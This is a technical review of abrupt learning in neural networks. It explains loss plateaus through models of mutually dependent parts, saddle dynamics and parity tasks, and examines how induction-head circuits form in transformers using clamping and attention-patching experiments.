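When all three parts start at the same value, they rise steeply together, and each is at 0.79 when their product passes one half. No part forms last, so this case doesn't fit the common description of a circuit that is missing only its last piece.

Parts that start at different small values become nearly equal before the jump. Multiplying the rule for *x*₁ by 2*x*₁ gives the rate of change of its square, 2P(1 − P), which is the same for every part. The squares therefore all rise by the same amount, and the differences between them stay constant. For example, two parts that start at 0.01 and 0.03 have squares that differ by 0.0008. When the weaker part reaches 0.3, still before the jump, the stronger is at about 0.301.

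A wider spread of starting values leaves more of a lag between the parts. If they start at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, they reach about 0.53, 0.21 and 0.19 after 2.6 units of time, and their product is still only 0.02. The product reaches 0.5 at about 5.0 units, when the parts are at 0.90, 0.75 and 0.74. The weakest part grows the most, but it has nearly caught up with the second-weakest before most of the improvement in the output.

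One part is clearly learned last only if the others start near their finished values. The missing part then gets a strong training signal immediately, so there is no plateau. A plateau caused by parts being useful only together requires at least two undeveloped parts. If an experiment finds a single part missing for a long time while the others are ready, the delay must have another cause, such as too few examples that need the part or the part being hard to learn in itself.

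Starting values can also be negative. If an odd number of them are, the product has the wrong sign and every part at first shrinks towards zero. When the part closest to zero crosses it, the product's sign becomes correct and all the parts start to grow.

### Layers as factors

The product model predates the debate about emergence. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived it in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* for deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Such a network can compute only what a single matrix could, but its loss still has plateaus and sudden drops during training because the layers' matrices are multiplied together.

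To solve the equations, they assumed uncorrelated inputs and starting weights that line up from layer to layer. The network then splits into independent modes, each of which links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs. With *n* weight matrices that start equally strong, the strength *u* of a mode follows

d*u*/d*t* = *n* × *u*^(2 − 2/*n*) × (*s* − *u*),

where *s* is how strongly the data link the two patterns. With *s* equal to 1, this is the product model again, written for P instead of *x*. For two matrices, the learning time is roughly 1/*s* times a logarithm of the starting strength, so the network learns strong links before weak ones and each link has its own S-shaped curve. Saxe and colleagues compared these curves with networks trained from small random weights on 32 items, whose 1,000 features came from a branching tree of categories. The formula was a reasonable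 approximation for linear networks. It also worked for networks with a nonlinear response, though they warn that this probably depends on the task.

They also found that even a very deep network learns with only a limited delay if it begins with certain weights, such as random orthogonal matrices (which preserve the lengths of vectors). These weights correspond to starting the factors in the product near 1.

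*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) extends the result to networks with smooth nonlinear activation functions. The first *r* layers start with weights of a small size ε, and the rest start with weights of ordinary size. The length of the first plateau doesn't depend on ε if *r* is 1, grows as log(1/ε) if *r* is 2, and grows as 1/ε^(*r* − 2) if *r* is 3 or more. Total depth changes only the constant factor, so a ten-layer network with two small layers has a plateau that grows as log(1/ε), as it would with only two parts. This agrees with the arithmetic above, where the number of poor parts determines the length of the wait and the finished parts hardly affect it.

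The length of the plateau is also inversely proportional to the strength of the linear correlation between inputs and targets, so doubling the correlation halves the wait. Rawal and DeWeese tested the formula on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). They fixed one constant from a single MNIST measurement, and the formula predicted the waiting times for other starting sizes and for CIFAR-10. Ordinary training with small random batches gave similar results. Their theory covers only the first drop in the loss and requires some linear correlation between the inputs and the target.

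### Vectors, matrices and an artificial attention head

A part of a real network is a direction in a space of many dimensions, and a single number does not capture how a direction turns. A somewhat richer model has to learn a matrix whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is *a*ᵢ × *b*ⱼ, the product of one number from a target vector **a** and one from a target vector **b**. Such a matrix has rank one. The network has two vectors of its own, **p** and **q**, and the loss is half the summed squared difference between the two matrices. Under gradient flow,

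d**p**/d*t* = **a** × (**b** · **q**) − **p** × |**q**|²,

and **q** follows the same rule with the roles exchanged. The term with **a** pulls **p** in the right direction, with a strength proportional to how far **q** already agrees with **b**. The other term shrinks **p**. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so **b** · **q** starts close to zero. In a space of 100 dimensions the typical cosine between two random directions is about 0.1, and in 10,000 dimensions it is about 0.01. Weights of ordinary size can thus still amount to a poor start.

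The loss first falls exponentially as the useless components of **p** and **q** shrink, then flattens while the useful components are still small, and finally drops along an S-shaped curve once the useful components reinforce each other. An early improvement in the loss can therefore come from the network shrinking the useless components it started with at random, before it has learned anything about the target.

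A matrix of rank *k* is a sum of *k* such products. In simulations with vectors of 100 numbers, a target of rank ten produced a similar curve to rank one, but with a longer plateau. At rank 100, the highest possible, the plateau disappeared, and the loss fell exponentially and then went straight into a slow tail. The plateau therefore doesn't shrink steadily as rank increases. It disappears at full rank because a hundred random vectors span the whole space, so every part of the target overlaps with something in the network and receives a signal from the start. The network also learns the vectors at different times, which smooths the total loss.

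A simplified attention head can be built from four low-rank matrices. One pair determines which positions the head reads, and the other determines what it copies from them. The head has no softmax, the step that turns matches into weights adding up to one, and its loss compares it directly with a target head instead of scoring predictions. The training signal for each matrix in one pair is multiplied by the agreement between the other pair and its target. That agreement can be negative at first, which pushes the matrix in the wrong direction, as with the negative numbers in the product model. But reversing the signs of two matrices together leaves the head unchanged, so there are several correct solutions, and one is probably near the starting point. In a simulation at rank two, the loss stayed nearly flat and then dropped suddenly.

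These results depend partly on the training method. Adam, an optimiser widely used for transformers, adjusts each weight's step size according to its recent gradients. In informal runs with Adam, the curves for low-rank targets kept their shape, and the plateau returned at full rank. With cross-entropy, the loss language models use, a rank-two target produced two plateaus, a rank-ten target often failed to reach zero loss, and a full-rank target again produced no plateau. There were only a handful of runs, and the number of bumps in a curve may vary with the seed.

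Two questions about this explanation remain open. The first is whether an S-shaped loss curve can come from a task that cannot be seen as having several parts. A single weight *x* that enters the output as its cube has the loss ½ × (1 − *x*³)², which follows the same curve as the loss for three equal parts, three times as fast. This example doesn't settle the question, because the cube could be seen as three copies of one part, but it does show that the shape of a loss curve isn't enough to count a circuit's parts. The second question is whether a low-rank task with several parts can be learned without an S-shaped curve.

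### From one plateau to the next

In the product model, the point where all the parts are zero is a saddle. The gradient is zero there, but the loss still falls in some directions. Training that starts near the saddle leaves it slowly because the gradient is small, and this slow period is the plateau.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) explains why a network's loss may plateau several times during training. It shows that the best solution a narrow network can reach is also a point of zero gradient in a wider one, usually a saddle. A wide network can therefore behave for a while as though it had a single unit (a neuron, an image filter or an attention head), until a second unit grows and the loss drops again. The loss at each plateau is the lowest the network can reach with the units in use at that stage.

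Units are learned one at a time for different reasons in different networks. In linear networks, strong patterns in the data are learned faster than weak ones. In a simplified form of attention, the heads differ slightly at the start, and training widens the gaps. Each head's contribution, *v*, is a product of several of its own weights, so it grows faster as it gets larger, roughly as d*v*/d*t* = *v*². If one head starts at 0.010 and another at 0.009, the first reaches 1 at time 99, when the second is still at 0.08.

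This competition is between heads that work side by side and whose outputs add up. The factors inside one head still depend on each other and grow together. A head that needs the output of a head in the previous layer is a different case. Zhang and colleagues analysed the speed of learning only for two-layer networks, and for deeper ones they offer simulations and a conjecture. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) report in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* that when a common type of deep network leaves the saddle at zero, a single direction dominates the best way out in its later layers. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), nobody has yet proved that deeper networks move from saddle to saddle throughout training.

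The theory predicts how to shorten a plateau, and its predictions match simulations. Adding heads shortened the plateaus of simplified attention, because more random starting values lie closer together. Adding neurons had little effect on the plateaus of linear networks. Giving the patterns in the data equal strength removed all but the first plateau in linear networks, but only shortened the plateaus in the attention model. Larger starting weights shortened them in both, and networks with large random starting weights generally don't show these dynamics. When Zhang and colleagues started a linear network with large, low-rank weights, the loss fell rapidly before reaching a plateau.

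### Learning which bits matter

Parity is perhaps the purest case of parts that are useless separately. Each input is a string of *n* random bits, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of *k* of them, but the network isn't told which *k*. If three of 50 bits matter, there are 19,600 possible triples, and the product of a triple with two of the right bits matches the correct answer exactly half the time, the same as a triple with none.

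In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on this task, using fresh examples at every step in their main experiments. In almost every design, the error stayed near 50 per cent for a long time and then fell rapidly. The inputs had 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which two, three or four mattered, and the batches ranged from one to 1,024 examples. In each setting, all 15 main network designs succeeded within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs at one or more learning rates. A small transformer also succeeded, but needed larger batches.

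Barak and colleagues made four observations that count against explaining such a curve by blind search, in which random changes to the weights eventually hit on the answer.

- The number of steps grew roughly as a power of *n*, with an exponent that depended on *k*. Random weights are close to a solution so rarely that a search among them should take a time exponential in *n*.
- In a million runs, none succeeded unusually early. Someone who guesses triples at random is as likely to be right on the first guess as on any later one, so a few runs should have finished almost at once.
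- Runs from the same starting weights had similar loss curves even when they saw different examples, so the outcome depended mainly on the start and not on lucky data.
- Wider networks soon stopped getting faster, although a wider network should speed up a random search by making more guesses at once.

A neuron's gradient can separate the bits that matter from those that don't, even when the neuron can't solve the task. In a small example, the input is five bits, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the first two. A single neuron with all its weights at 1 outputs the sum of the bits if that is positive and zero otherwise. Training pushes each weight by the average of the correct answer times that weight's bit, counting only inputs with a positive sum. For the first bit, this product equals the second bit, which tends to be +1 when the sum is positive, so the push is +0.1875.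 The second bit's weight gets the same push by symmetry. For each of the other three bits, the product involves that bit and the first two, and the push is −0.0625.

This difference, which Barak and colleagues call a Fourier gap, shrinks as the task grows, in proportion to 1/*n*^((*k* − 1)/2) for a neuron that starts like this one. A large enough batch reveals the gap in a single step. With small batches, noise hides the gap at each step, so its effect has to accumulate over many steps. Barak and colleagues found that the largest change in any weight since the start of training grew steadily during the plateau, which distinguished real learning from training on noise. Their proof for ordinary networks requires large batches and a particular kind of starting weights, but their experiments worked even with one example per step.

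Barak and colleagues also studied a network that multiplies *k* sums together, each over its own block of bits with one relevant bit. The expected push on each relevant weight is the product of the other relevant weights, as in the product model but without the factor 1 − P. If *k* is 3 and every weight starts at 1, the relevant weights grow as 1/(1 − *t*), so they only double by time 0.5 but reach 10 by time 0.9. To affect the error, they must stand out from the combined noise of the irrelevant weights in their block, which is about the square root of the block's size. Barak and colleagues proved that for *k* of at least 3 and large blocks, nearly all of the training time passes before the error falls to 49 per cent.

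In another experiment, a deep network reached near-perfect accuracy when all its layers were trained together, but never did better than guessing when they were trained one at a time. The parity results also suggest an answer to the second open question. Two of the designs, both wide networks whose neurons raise their input to the *k*th power, had no plateau, and their error fell roughly in a straight line from the start. With hundreds of such neurons, crude versions of the right combination are probably present already, as they are for a matrix of full rank. A task can therefore require all its parts together and still be learned without a plateau, at least by a suitable network.

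Parity also falls outside Rawal and DeWeese's theory. No single bit correlates with the answer, so the quantity that sets the plateau's length in their theory is zero. The network has to escape the plateau through a weaker effect, on a different timescale.

### Differences from training a language model

In the product model each part has only one use, but a transformer's layers add to a running vector, so an early head's output can affect the prediction directly as well as through its partner. Even a slight independent use, modeled as a constant extra push of 0.001 on each of the three equal parts, would cut the wait from 99 to about 39. A head that looks at the previous token is likely to have such uses in ordinary text.

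An idealised optimiser that moved every part at the same speed, however small its gradient, would remove mutual dependence from the product model. The parts would grow in a straight line and only their product would curve upwards, so the curve would come from joint scoring alone. Adam partly evens out the speeds, but it scales each weight's steps by the whole gradient, most of which comes from text unrelated to the circuit. The low-rank simulations with Adam still had plateaus even without this noise.

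A language model learns many things at once, each with its own timing, so the plateau of one circuit may not be visible in the average loss. To see it, a researcher has to look at the loss on examples that need the circuit.

The biggest gap is that nobody knows in advance what starting value to assign to a half-formed attention head. A tenfold change in that value changes the length of the plateau tenfold with three parts and a hundredfold with four, so someone who chose the value afterwards could fit a plateau of almost any length. An observed plateau is therefore weak evidence that the parts depend on each other, and clamping a part is a much stronger test.

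## Induction heads, a copying circuit studied part by part during training

Researchers have applied clamping to the best-studied circuit in transformers, a small copying circuit. When the current token has appeared earlier in a text, the circuit raises the probability of the token that followed it last time. The head that does the copying, called an induction head, relies on another head in an earlier layer.

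### The circuit on a short sequence

Suppose a text contains the tokens A B, then some other tokens, then A again. The circuit predicts B in three steps.

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head adds a record of A to the vector at B. It does the same everywhere, so every position ends up with a record of its predecessor.
2. At the second A, the induction head forms a query from the current token. Its keys come from the records of predecessors and not from the tokens themselves, so the best match is the position that follows the first A, which is B's.
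3. The induction head copies the token at that position into the vector at the second A, which makes B a more likely prediction.

The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training, so researchers test for it with a sequence of random tokens that appears twice. A head counts as an induction head if, during the second pass, it attends to the token that followed the current token in the first pass and makes the model more likely to output it. The test covers only the second head's behaviour and doesn't identify the earlier heads that supply the records.

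This normally takes two layers, like the look-up in the name-and-letter task. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites theoretical work showing that a one-layer model can do the task only if its vectors become exponentially longer.

### An abrupt change early in training

For *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, or how much a model gains from reading more of a text, by comparing its loss on the 50th token with its loss on the 500th. In models with at least two layers, the difference stayed below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, then reached about 0.4 by 5 billion. A difference of 0.4 corresponds to giving the right token about one and a half times the probability.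 The difference then stayed the same for the rest of training and was similar in models of very different sizes. Models with one layer never gained much. Induction heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the same period in which the loss curve has its bump.

Individual predictions changed in ways that fit the copying rule, including cases where the rule gives the wrong answer. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, the models got better at finishing the name "Dursley" after its first appearance. They got worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A general improvement in the use of context would not produce that error.

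So far, this evidence is only a coincidence in time, and Olsson and colleagues give reasons for caution. They had only about 15 checkpoints for their large models, so two separate changes could fall between the same two checkpoints by chance. A third change could also have caused both. For example, the models might first learn to combine the work of different layers during this window, which would make induction heads and many other circuits possible.

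Two experiments provide causal evidence. In the first, the researchers switched off induction heads in finished models. In small models made only of attention layers, nearly all in-context learning disappeared. The result was less conclusive for small models that also have layers of ordinary neurons, and they didn't run the test on the largest models. Barez and colleagues point out that switching off heads in a finished model shows that the ability needs them at that checkpoint, but not that it arose because they formed.

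The second experiment changed how the circuit forms. In what Olsson and colleagues call a "smeared key" model, the key of each head at position *j* is a mixture of two keys,

*s* × *k*ⱼ + (1 − *s*) × *k*ⱼ₋₁,

where *s* is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns for itself. If *s* is close to 0, the key at B's position is the key of A, and the second A can match it directly. The architecture thus supplies most of what the previous-token head would have had to learn. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and models with two or more layers acquired it earlier than usual.

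The one-layer result also weakens the alternative explanation, at least for small models, because a one-layer model has no second layer to combine with the first. The change made less difference to larger models, and Olsson and colleagues conclude only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning.

The experiment shows that the missing first part held the ability back. Mutual dependence between the parts predicts this result, but so does a prerequisite order in which the previous-token head must be learned first. Telling the two explanations apart requires studying how the remaining parts are learned once the first is in place.

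### Clamping one computation at a time

Singh and colleagues did this with a task that forces a small transformer to use its context. Each sequence consists of an image, its label, a second image, its label, and then one of the two images again, and the network has to give the repeated image's label. The images are handwritten characters from 50 classes, and each sequence assigns two of five labels at random, so memorising pairings from earlier sequences doesn't help. In the copying rule, the image is A and its label is B. The network had two attention layers with eight heads each, and a normal training run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop.

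Accuracy first rose from 20 to 50 per cent, when the network learned to divide its probability between the two labels in the sequence and ignore the other three. After a plateau, it rose to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed. The finished network generalised well to characters from new classes and to pairs of labels it had never seen together.

Singh and colleagues divide the circuit's work into five computations.

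1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token.
2. It copies that token's content into the current position.
3. The second-layer head reads its query, its key and the content to be copied from the right parts of the vectors, where several signals lie on top of each other.
4. It matches the query to the right key.
5. It copies the content to the output.

They then trained networks with one or more of these computations clamped. To clamp matching, for instance, they fixed the second-layer head's attention entirely on the correct label. To clamp copying, they used the head's attention scores for the two labels directly as the network's scores for those labels. Each network had a single active head in the second layer, which is enough to produce the plateau and the drop.

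| Clamped throughout training | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All five computations | A plateau, then a drop that takes about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention in one head (1) | 2 to 5 | Much the same as with nothing clamped |
| All of layer 1 (1 and 2) | 3 to 5 | Still a sudden drop, but it takes only about 75,000 iterations |
| Matching (1, 2, 4 and the query and key half of 3) | Copying | A smooth exponential fall with no plateau |
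| Copying (5 and the other half of 3) | Matching, including layer 1 | A short plateau, then a drop that takes about 50,000 iterations |
| Layer 1 and copying | The second layer's part of matching | Close to a smooth exponential fall |

Singh and colleagues infer three interacting subcircuits from these curves. The first, in layer 1, attends to the previous token and copies it forward. The second matches queries with keys in the induction head, and the third copies the label to the output. When only query-key matching or only label copying is left to learn, the loss falls smoothly. When query-key matching is left along with either of the other two, the loss still drops suddenly, and learning takes longest when all three are left. The product of learned numbers predicts this pattern, which is the best evidence that mutual dependence can produce a jump in a transformer. Earlier accounts had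 concentrated on the first two subcircuits and treated label copying as easy.

None of these clamps leaves layer 1 as the only thing to learn, so nobody has seen whether the network would learn it smoothly by itself. Clamping previous-token attention alone also made almost no difference, whereas in the product model any finished part shortens the wait considerably. The short sequences probably explain this. An untrained head that attends evenly already gives the preceding image half its weight at the first label and a quarter at the second, so this part starts well above zero.

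Clamping attention heads can also stop them from doing other useful work. When Singh and colleagues forced all eight first-layer heads to attend to the previous token, learning became much slower. They suspect that some of these heads normally help with copying by moving labels forward.

Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from normal training, supplied perfect matching at each one, and used the remaining loss to measure how good copying was. Copying improved suddenly across these checkpoints. When they instead clamped matching from the start of training, copying improved smoothly, so the suddenness in the normal run came from copying's dependence on the rest of the circuit. Measurements from the normal run alone would not have revealed this, the study's main result.

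### Different data delay different subcircuits

The circuit formed later when the training data contained more classes of characters or more labels. Clamping showed that adding classes slowed the learning of matching but not of copying, presumably because the head has to tell more characters apart. It also showed that copying took much longer to learn with more labels, while the time to learn matching stayed the same.

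When Singh and colleagues clamped only layer 1 and let the other two subcircuits learn, adding either classes or labels slowed learning, and they could no longer tell from the curves which subcircuit was responsible. They suggest that a large vocabulary may delay induction heads in language models, because every token is a possible label. They did not test this, but their results show that which subcircuit delays the ability can change with the data.

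### Which part is learned last

The common story of this circuit puts the previous-token head first. Theoretical work on simplified transformers arrives at the opposite order.

Gautam Reddy (2023), studying how abrupt learning arises in a classification task, describes a reduced model with three adjustable numbers, which represent attention to the preceding item, matching and output. Singh and colleagues consider Reddy's account of the transition correlational because it follows quantities through ordinary training without intervening on them. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, explain how gradient descent would learn Reddy's three numbers.

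Muşat and colleagues study a network that has two attention layers with one head each. It keeps each layer's output separate from its input, so the signals don't have to be disentangled. The network reads *N* pairs of an item and a label, then one of the items again. They prove that if all weights start at zero, training can move them in only 19 directions, however large the network is. In their experiments, the weights moved far in only three of these directions, the same three as in Reddy's model. A network that could change only in these three directions learned the task in almost the same way and slightly faster.

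The three numbers always grow in a fixed order.

- **Output.** Untrained attention is spread evenly, so the second layer returns an average of everything in the context. The right label is a small part of that average, roughly in proportion to 1/*N*. Passing the average on therefore lowers the loss a little, and the time this step takes is proportional to *N*.
- **Matching.** Once the output works, better attention in the second layer pays off. Evenly spread attention in the first layer has already left a faint trace of each item at its label, again of strength about 1/*N*. The two weak signals multiply, so the push on matching is proportional to 1/*N*² and this step takes a time proportional to *N*².
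- **Attention to the preceding item.** With the other two in place, this number gets a strong signal and grows quickly.

Doubling the number of pairs therefore makes the whole wait about four times as long, and experiments with the simplified network confirmed this. In the product model, parts that start at exactly zero never move, and nobody knows what starting value to give a half-formed head. The theory supplies that value for the simplified network, where attention with zero weights is spread evenly over the context and so already does a little of each job. The length of the context determines how much.

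The result combines two of the readings. The parts form in a fixed order, as in the prerequisite-order reading, but the network can learn matching only because a crude version of the last part exists from the start, as in the mutual-dependence reading. The last part completes the circuit but doesn't cause the long wait, which is mostly due to the weak signal for matching.

The proof of the order and the waiting times assumes that every update uses the exact average over all possible data, that all inputs are perpendicular to each other, and that the question is always about the last pair. A previous-token head also has other uses in ordinary text, so it may well form earlier there than the theory predicts.

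Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, found a similar order in a different task. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probability of each token depends only on the token before it. Every sequence came from a new chain, so the network had to work out the probabilities from the sequence itself. For example, in one chain the next token might be *a* 90 per cent of the time after an *a* and 60 per cent of the time after a *b*. About 86 per cent of the tokens are then *a*, and a network that only counts tokens will always predict *a* with about 86 per cent confidence. To do better, it has to attend to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token and use their frequencies. An attention head that does this is a statistical version of an induction head.

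The networks first treated all tokens as equally likely, then learned to count tokens and stayed on a plateau, and finally switched rapidly to the right solution. One-layer networks never made the switch. In a simplified version of the network, Edelman and colleagues calculated the first steps of training by hand. The first step correctly pushes the second layer towards matching each token with itself, but it pushes the first layer mainly towards the current token, which is wrong. The first layer begins to favour the previous token only at the second step, when the second layer is already partly right. Edelman and colleagues saw signs of the same order in full transformers, though the evidence was less clear.

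When the researchers trained networks on chains in which all tokens are equally common, counting was useless, and the networks learned the right solution much faster and without a long plateau. This held even when they tested the networks on the original kind of chain. The change had not supplied any part of the circuit or made one easier to build, so some of the original plateau was due to the simpler solution, which drew the first layer towards the wrong position. So not all of the plateau before an induction head forms is evidence that the circuit needs all its parts.

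### When the circuit forms in language models

Aoyama and colleagues measured when induction heads start to form in language models trained on ordinary text. If each update uses *B* sequences of *C* tokens, the number of updates before the heads start to form is about

574,000 / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62).

The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed points across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size made no significant difference, and repeated runs with other seeds gave similar results.

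With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With sequences twice as long, it gives about 1,800 updates, or 60 million tokens. The circuit thus forms after fewer updates when contexts are longer, whereas in Muşat and colleagues' theory longer contexts delay it. Their theory describes a different situation, in which a longer context only adds wrong answers to choose from and each update is already free of noise. In real training, a longer context also adds data to every update and more repeated phrases to learn from.

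Aoyama and colleagues tested repetition separately by selecting text with more or fewer repeated pairs of tokens. More repetition made the induction scores rise more steeply but did not change when the rise began. With too little repetition, or with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, no induction heads formed. The share of correct predictions rose slightly later than the other measures, because a prediction counts as correct only when the right token is the model's first choice. The attention scores don't depend on that rule, and they also changed abruptly.

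*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) provides evidence that the jump is not caused by a sudden supply of suitable training examples. It estimated which training samples contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly over the whole run. Influential samples from well before or after the transition worked just as well when the researchers inserted them during it. The heads also continued to develop when the researchers masked 95 per cent of the samples in that window. The paper concludes that the effect of training accumulates steadily until it reaches a threshold. Mutual dependence between the parts would also explain these observations, without a threshold, because the same amount of useful data has more effect on each part as the others improve.

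It is harder to tell when the circuit forms in larger models, because researchers depend on the checkpoints that developers publish. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) examined up to ten checkpoints each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. All three use about 1 billion parameters per token, though OLMoE has 7 billion in total and uses a different subset of them for each token. Xu counted a head as part of the induction circuit if it attended to the right position at least 50 times as strongly as to others.

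In Pythia, the strongest head was still far below that threshold after 1.07 billion tokens and far above it at the next checkpoint in the series, after 6.3 billion. An additional measurement found a head above the threshold after about 2.1 billion. This agrees with Aoyama and colleagues' formula, which puts the start of the heads' formation in Pythia at about 0.8 billion tokens. OLMoE already had induction heads at its first published checkpoint, after 20 billion tokens, so its published checkpoints can't show how abruptly they formed.

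Xu also found a possible progress measure, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a head's output varies across inputs. For Pythia's strongest induction head, it rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, before the head began attending to the right positions. The measure also rises for heads with other functions, so it shows that a head is specialising but not which function it will have.

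### Several heads for each job, and different heads over time

Trained networks rarely have just one head for each job, although "the last component" suggests a single missing head. In Singh and colleagues' network, all eight second-layer heads behaved to some extent like induction heads, and their contributions added up. Because of this duplication, switching off a single head did almost no harm. The researchers also trained the network with only one second-layer head active from the start, repeating this for each of the eight. Every version learned the task, but later than the full network did, so the extra heads weren't necessary for the ability but made it appear sooner.

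The heads also influenced each other. The head that was third slowest when trained alone was the second to form in the full network, perhaps because the first head's presence helped it.

Barez and colleagues cite this work as a case in which many heads develop gradually and their sum produces the sharp transition. That doesn't fit the experiments with a single second-layer head, which still had a plateau and a sudden drop without other second-layer heads to add to it. The transition is sudden because subcircuits multiply each other's effect, while duplicate heads mostly affect its timing.

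The first layer also had duplicates. Three of its heads attended to the previous token, and each alone was enough to lift at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. The connections between the layers were many-to-many, so no induction head was completed by the formation of one particular first-layer head. Singh and colleagues also gave a new network a finished first layer, and the second layer learned much faster when both layers came from the same starting weights than when the first layer came from another run.

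The heads that become induction heads can also differ from run to run. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) compared three runs of a model with 144 heads that differed only in their seeds. Twelve heads became induction heads, each in only one run. When the runs instead started from a network already trained on English, four heads became induction heads in at least one run, and three of them did so in every run.

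Even within one run, the set of induction heads changes. Xu found two-thirds of the final induction heads within the first 0.3 to 2 per cent of training, though the final circuits had only three or four heads. The early circuits also contained heads that later dropped out. Of all the heads in the early or final circuits, only about a third were in both. In OLMo, this was because one early head was later joined by two more. In the other two models, some of the strongest early heads lost the induction pattern. One OLMoE head at first attended to the right position 165 times as strongly as to others, but later only three times as strongly.

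To see whether the network still needed such heads, Xu switched them off on sequences of random tokens.

| Heads switched off | Change in accuracy when the circuit formed | Change in accuracy at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia heads that later dropped out | −10.2 points | +0.3 points |
| OLMoE heads that later dropped out | −10.3 points | −4.0 points |

The finished models solve only 4 to 5 per cent of these artificial sequences, so a loss of four points is nearly all of their accuracy. The difference between the models depends on what the heads did next. Pythia's heads had begun to attend to the first token of the text, as heads often do when they have nothing to add to the output. OLMoE's two strongest heads had begun to attend to the previous occurrence of the current token, which is the first A rather than the B that followed it. Xu regards finding that earlier occurrence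 as a step of the induction circuit, so these heads would have changed roles within the circuit.

Each model had only one training run, and only OLMoE had heads that changed function in this way, so it is unclear how common such changes are. But another OLMoE head supports Xu's interpretation. It attended to earlier occurrences throughout training and never behaved like an induction head, yet switching it off lowered performance by 3.2 points, compared with about half a point for random heads in the same layer. The simple circuit of a previous-token head and an induction head does not include such a head, so OLMoE probably uses an additional mechanism. The ability partly depends on this head, but a search for heads with the induction pattern would have missed it.

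## Supplying or suppressing attention patterns in language models

Singh and colleagues could clamp the parts of the induction circuit because they already knew what they were. Baherwani and colleagues looked for the missing parts of an ability without starting from a known circuit, by patching attention patterns from one Pythia checkpoint into the one before it.

### An ability brought out one checkpoint early

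They studied four abilities, with a single prompt for each.

- In the repetition task, the model reads a string that ends in 9, then the same string without its last token, and has to supply the 9.
- In a shorter version, the prompt contains a word that the model reads as two tokens, "atten" and "tion". After a second "atten", it has to predict "tion".
- In pattern completion, it has to predict the next entry of a numbered list.
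- In indirect object identification, it reads that Mary and John went to a shop and that John gave a drink to someone, and it has to name Mary.

Once a model acquired an ability, it kept it at later checkpoints, so the researchers could use binary search to find when the ability appeared. They tested a middle checkpoint, then the middle of the half that had to contain the change, and so on. Eight tests are enough for 154 checkpoints.

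The probability of the right token stayed very low until the ability appeared, then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. All-or-nothing marking can't cause a jump in a probability, though plotting probability exaggerates the steepness somewhat. If the model's score for the right token rises steadily relative to the others, its probability can go from 0.1 per cent to 1, 9, 50 and 91 per cent in equal steps of training. But most neighbouring checkpoints are only 0.7 per cent of the run apart, so the change is fast on any scale.

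The researchers then ran the prompt through the first checkpoint that had the ability and recorded every head's attention pattern. They ran the same prompt through the previous checkpoint, replacing one head's pattern with the recorded one. They left the weights unchanged, so the head still copied the earlier checkpoint's information, but from the positions it now attended to. After testing every head, they ranked the heads by how much each had raised the probability of the correct token, then imposed the patterns of up to 16 of them together.

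This recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints, and patching more heads had a larger effect. In the repetition task, two of the selected heads had easily interpreted patterns. Both had changed from roughly even attention, one to attending to the previous token and the other to attending to the token to be copied. Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the model needs both. In the indirect-object task, the change in the head they illustrate corrected an existing pattern. The head had attended to both names, with considerable weight on John, and at the next checkpoint most of its weight was on Mary.

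### What the patched patterns bring with them

The experiment changed only the earlier checkpoint's attention patterns, so it is strong evidence that the checkpoint could already use the right information once its heads attended to the right positions. It doesn't show that the missing patterns depended on each other.

The ranking is poorly suited to finding such dependence. If two heads were useless without each other, patching either one alone would do nothing, and a ranking by individual effects would miss both. A recorded pattern also reflects how earlier layers affect where the head attends, so in an induction circuit, imposing the copying head's recorded pattern already supplies what the previous-token head would contribute. To demonstrate a joint requirement, the researchers would have to patch each head alone and then both together, and find that the joint effect exceeds the sum of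 the separate effects. They instead varied the number of patched heads, so the case for a joint requirement in the repetition task rests mainly on what other work has established about this circuit.

The patch also goes back only one checkpoint, which is too close to the jump to distinguish mutual dependence from prerequisite order. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) instead patched a model with random weights, using the fourth layer's output from step 5,000 of normal training. At that step, the fourth layer contained previous-token heads, but neither it nor earlier layers had strong induction heads. The patch made some later heads, whose weights were still random, begin to attend in the induction pattern. Several of these became the strongest induction heads by the end of normal training. A faint tendency towards induction heads, the second part of the circuit, was therefore present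 from the start, as mutual dependence requires.

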